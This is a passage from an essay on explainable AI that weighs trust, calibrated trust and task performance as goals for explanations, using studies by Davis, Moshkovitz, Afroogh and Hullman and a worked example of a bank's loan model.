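Davis and colleagues trace the argument for making trust a goal of explanations to research on recommender systems, which suggest things like films or books. Bilgic and Mooney argued in 2005 that a recommender system helps people only if they trust its suggestions enough to accept them. Developers believed their systems worked and wanted a sceptical public to use them. The goal is still common. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, and 20 named enhancing trust as an aim of their explanations.

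A system's total benefit depends on how many people use it and how much it helps each of them. Suppose an unexplained diagnostic tool improves a doctor's accuracy by five percentage points, but only 40% of doctors use it. The average gain across all doctors is two points. If an explained version improves accuracy by only four points but 80% of doctors use it, the average gain is 3.2 points. An experiment that assigns every doctor to use one version or the other would favour the unexplained tool, even though its total benefit is smaller.

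Doctors may also have good reasons to avoid an unexplained tool. A reader commenting on *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, points out that a radiologist may be legally and morally responsible for a decision made with an AI's help. If something goes wrong, "The machine was right 99.9% of the time in tests" may be a poor defence. An explanation that gives the radiologist a meaningful way to review the advice could increase use of the tool, even if it doesn't improve decisions on average.

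This argument assumes that the system deserves to be used. Davis and colleagues warn that designing explanations to increase trust may hide what a system can actually do, and compare it to "metric hacking", or improving a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. They think trust should grow as people find that a system is reliable and helps them. There is also little evidence that explanations increase use. In most of the experiments that Reinhard and colleagues reviewed, explanations did not significantly change people's intention to use a system. A company that cares about adoption can measure it directly by tracking how many people use each version and for how long.

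Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, question whether people need explanations to use AI systems. They take reliance to mean depending on a system because it performs consistently, which people can do without understanding it. They therefore want qualified experts to test and certify AI systems, rather than have explanations added to opaque models after training. The bank could compare its model's predictions with what past borrowers did and tell the officers how often the model was right.

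Certification would give officers a better reason to rely on the model than a persuasive chart does. But an average is weak evidence about whether the model is wrong about a particular applicant, and it gives a refused applicant nothing to contest. Afroogh and colleagues also argue that an explanation of an opaque model must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a completely faithful one would make the model transparent. This is a serious objection to a simple model that imitates a complicated one. It is less convincing for a single counterfactual, because the bank can enter £3,000 instead of £9,000 for Ines's debts and check that the score falls to 0.48.

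### Calibrated trust

People can trust a system too much as well as too little. WUN's *Calibrating Trust Through Explainable AI* (2026), a description of a research project, identifies both problems among users of generative AI. An interface that only raises trust would help users who trust too little and harm those who trust too much. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants expected a system to be right in 67.3% of cases, although it was right in only 42.9%. A good explanation should have lowered these participants' trust.

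Calibration is most useful when people's trust varies from case to case. Suppose the bank's model is right about 95% of salaried applicants but only 45% of self-employed ones, and an officer working alone is right about 70% of both. Of 100 applicants, 70 are salaried. If the officer follows all of the model's advice, 80 decisions are correct on average. If she follows it only for salaried applicants and uses her own judgement for the rest, 87.5 are correct, which is better than either she or the model would do alone. An officer who trusts the model 80% for everybody is perfectly calibrated on average, but that doesn't help her decide when to overrule it. Knowing where the model is weak may also prepare an officer for a rise in self-employed applicants.

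Davis and colleagues accept that appropriate trust is a better goal than more trust, but they object to measuring it. They find the concept ambiguous and think researchers can measure and replicate more relevant outcomes. In the skin-cancer study, for example, the same trust rating could be too high or too low depending on the benchmark. If the officer's trust is well calibrated, she should make better decisions, and researchers can measure those. Davis and colleagues think studies of explanations should measure trust only when they follow people over time, in real use, and consider the entire system.

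Calibration still has value despite this objection. A gain in accuracy shows that an explanation helped with one set of cases, but not whether officers would know when to stop following the model if it got worse. Researchers could test this without a trust questionnaire by lowering the model's accuracy for some kinds of applicant and recording whether officers follow its advice on those applicants less often.

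### Improvement on a defined task

Davis and colleagues want researchers to name a task and test whether people do it better with the explanation. They list five broad uses for explanations: finding a model's faults, choosing between models, understanding a model, working with one, and challenging its decisions. To test whether an explanation helps people find faults, researchers could work out why a model made certain mistakes, then ask developers to identify the reasons with or without the explanation. Davis and colleagues would treat trust as a result of using a helpful system, not as a measure of the explanation.

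This approach can produce a clear positive result. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, people identified a tree's species from a photograph of a single leaf, which most could not do unaided. When they saw only the classifier's answer, they did about as well as the classifier, which Davis and colleagues take as a sign that they trusted it too much. They did better than the classifier when they also saw an explanation.

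Moshkovitz and colleagues make a similar case six years later. Their checklist for papers on explainability gives "helps trust" as an example of a vague claim about an explanation's use. They want user tests to measure whether explanations improve performance on a specific task, not whether users find them plausible or satisfying. The survey shows why satisfaction is a poor substitute. About three quarters of respondents said explanations had helped moderately or significantly, but 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have been unusually enthusiastic.

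In her blog post, Hullman describes a way to judge how much an explanation could help, which she developed with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. It treats the task as a decision problem, with a set of possible actions, an uncertain fact about the world and a rule for scoring each action. If *a* is the action, *θ* the uncertain fact, *x* the information about the case and *S* the score, the most that the information can add is

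E[max over *a* of E(*S*(*a*, *θ*) | *x*)] − max over *a* of E[*S*(*a*, *θ*)].

The first term is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who uses the information about each case, and the second is the best score possible from taking the same action every time. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would repay and each correct decision scores one point. Lending to everybody scores 80. If an ideal decision-maker who used the files would score 84, the information in them is worth at most four points. If reasons then raise the officers' score from 81 to 82 in an experiment, the gain is only one point, but it is a third of the improvement that was still possible.

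An explanation computed only from the file and the model's prediction gives this ideal reader no new information, because she has already extracted everything relevant from the file. It can help real officers only by making them notice or use something they would have missed. Hullman therefore recommends calculating the possible gain before running an experiment, and checking how much the files could add to the judgements people already make. If there is little to gain, a null result is more informative about the task than about the explanation.

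A small experiment will usually miss an effect of the size Haag found. Davis and colleagues are therefore too strict when they write that an experiment falsifies the claim that an explanation is useful if the groups with and without it do not differ significantly. A confidence interval that excludes any worthwhile benefit would be better evidence that the explanation is useless.

The broader objection is that a benchmark may leave out things people care about. Another reader of Hullman's post imagines an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explained that the department mistreats women, she might enrol anyway out of indignation. She would do worse on a benchmark of expected regret, but she would have acted on her own values. The reader also argues that imposing unexplained decisions on people fails to respect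 them as persons. Hullman agrees that a full account of explanations should cover cases where researchers have defined the decision problem wrongly, but says this does not excuse most of the unclear research on explanations.

Researchers can still define a task that tests part of what a refused applicant needs. Davis and colleagues include people affected by a decision among the users of explanations, and ask how they can correct a model that is wrong about them. Researchers could plant an error in a loan file, such as a false record of a missed repayment, and test whether applicants find it more often with an explanation than without one. They could not use this test to decide whether Ines is owed a reason when her file is correct and she cannot change the result.
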